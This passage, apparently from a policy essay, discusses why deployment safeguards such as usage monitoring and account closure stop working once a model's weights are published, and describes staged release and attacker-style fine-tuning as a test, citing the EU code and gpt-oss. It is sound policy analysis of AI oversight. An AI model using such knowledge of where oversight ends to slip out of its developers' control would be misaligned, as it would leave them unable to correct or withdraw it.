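None of these measures works once anyone can download the weights, because the developer can no longer see how people use the model or close their accounts. It can still test the model again and warn others, but withdrawing the model removes only the official copy. The original test also goes out of date, as Clymer warned, because outsiders can apply later training methods, such as the kind that produced o1, to the published weights.

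The EU code suggests that developers might at first hold back the weights and offer the model only through their own servers. They could then learn from months of use before deciding whether to publish the weights. But those users can't do everything that people with the weights can, so developers should also fine-tune the model the way an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Once the weights are published, the safety margin still has to cover whatever people discover for as long as they keep using copies of the model.
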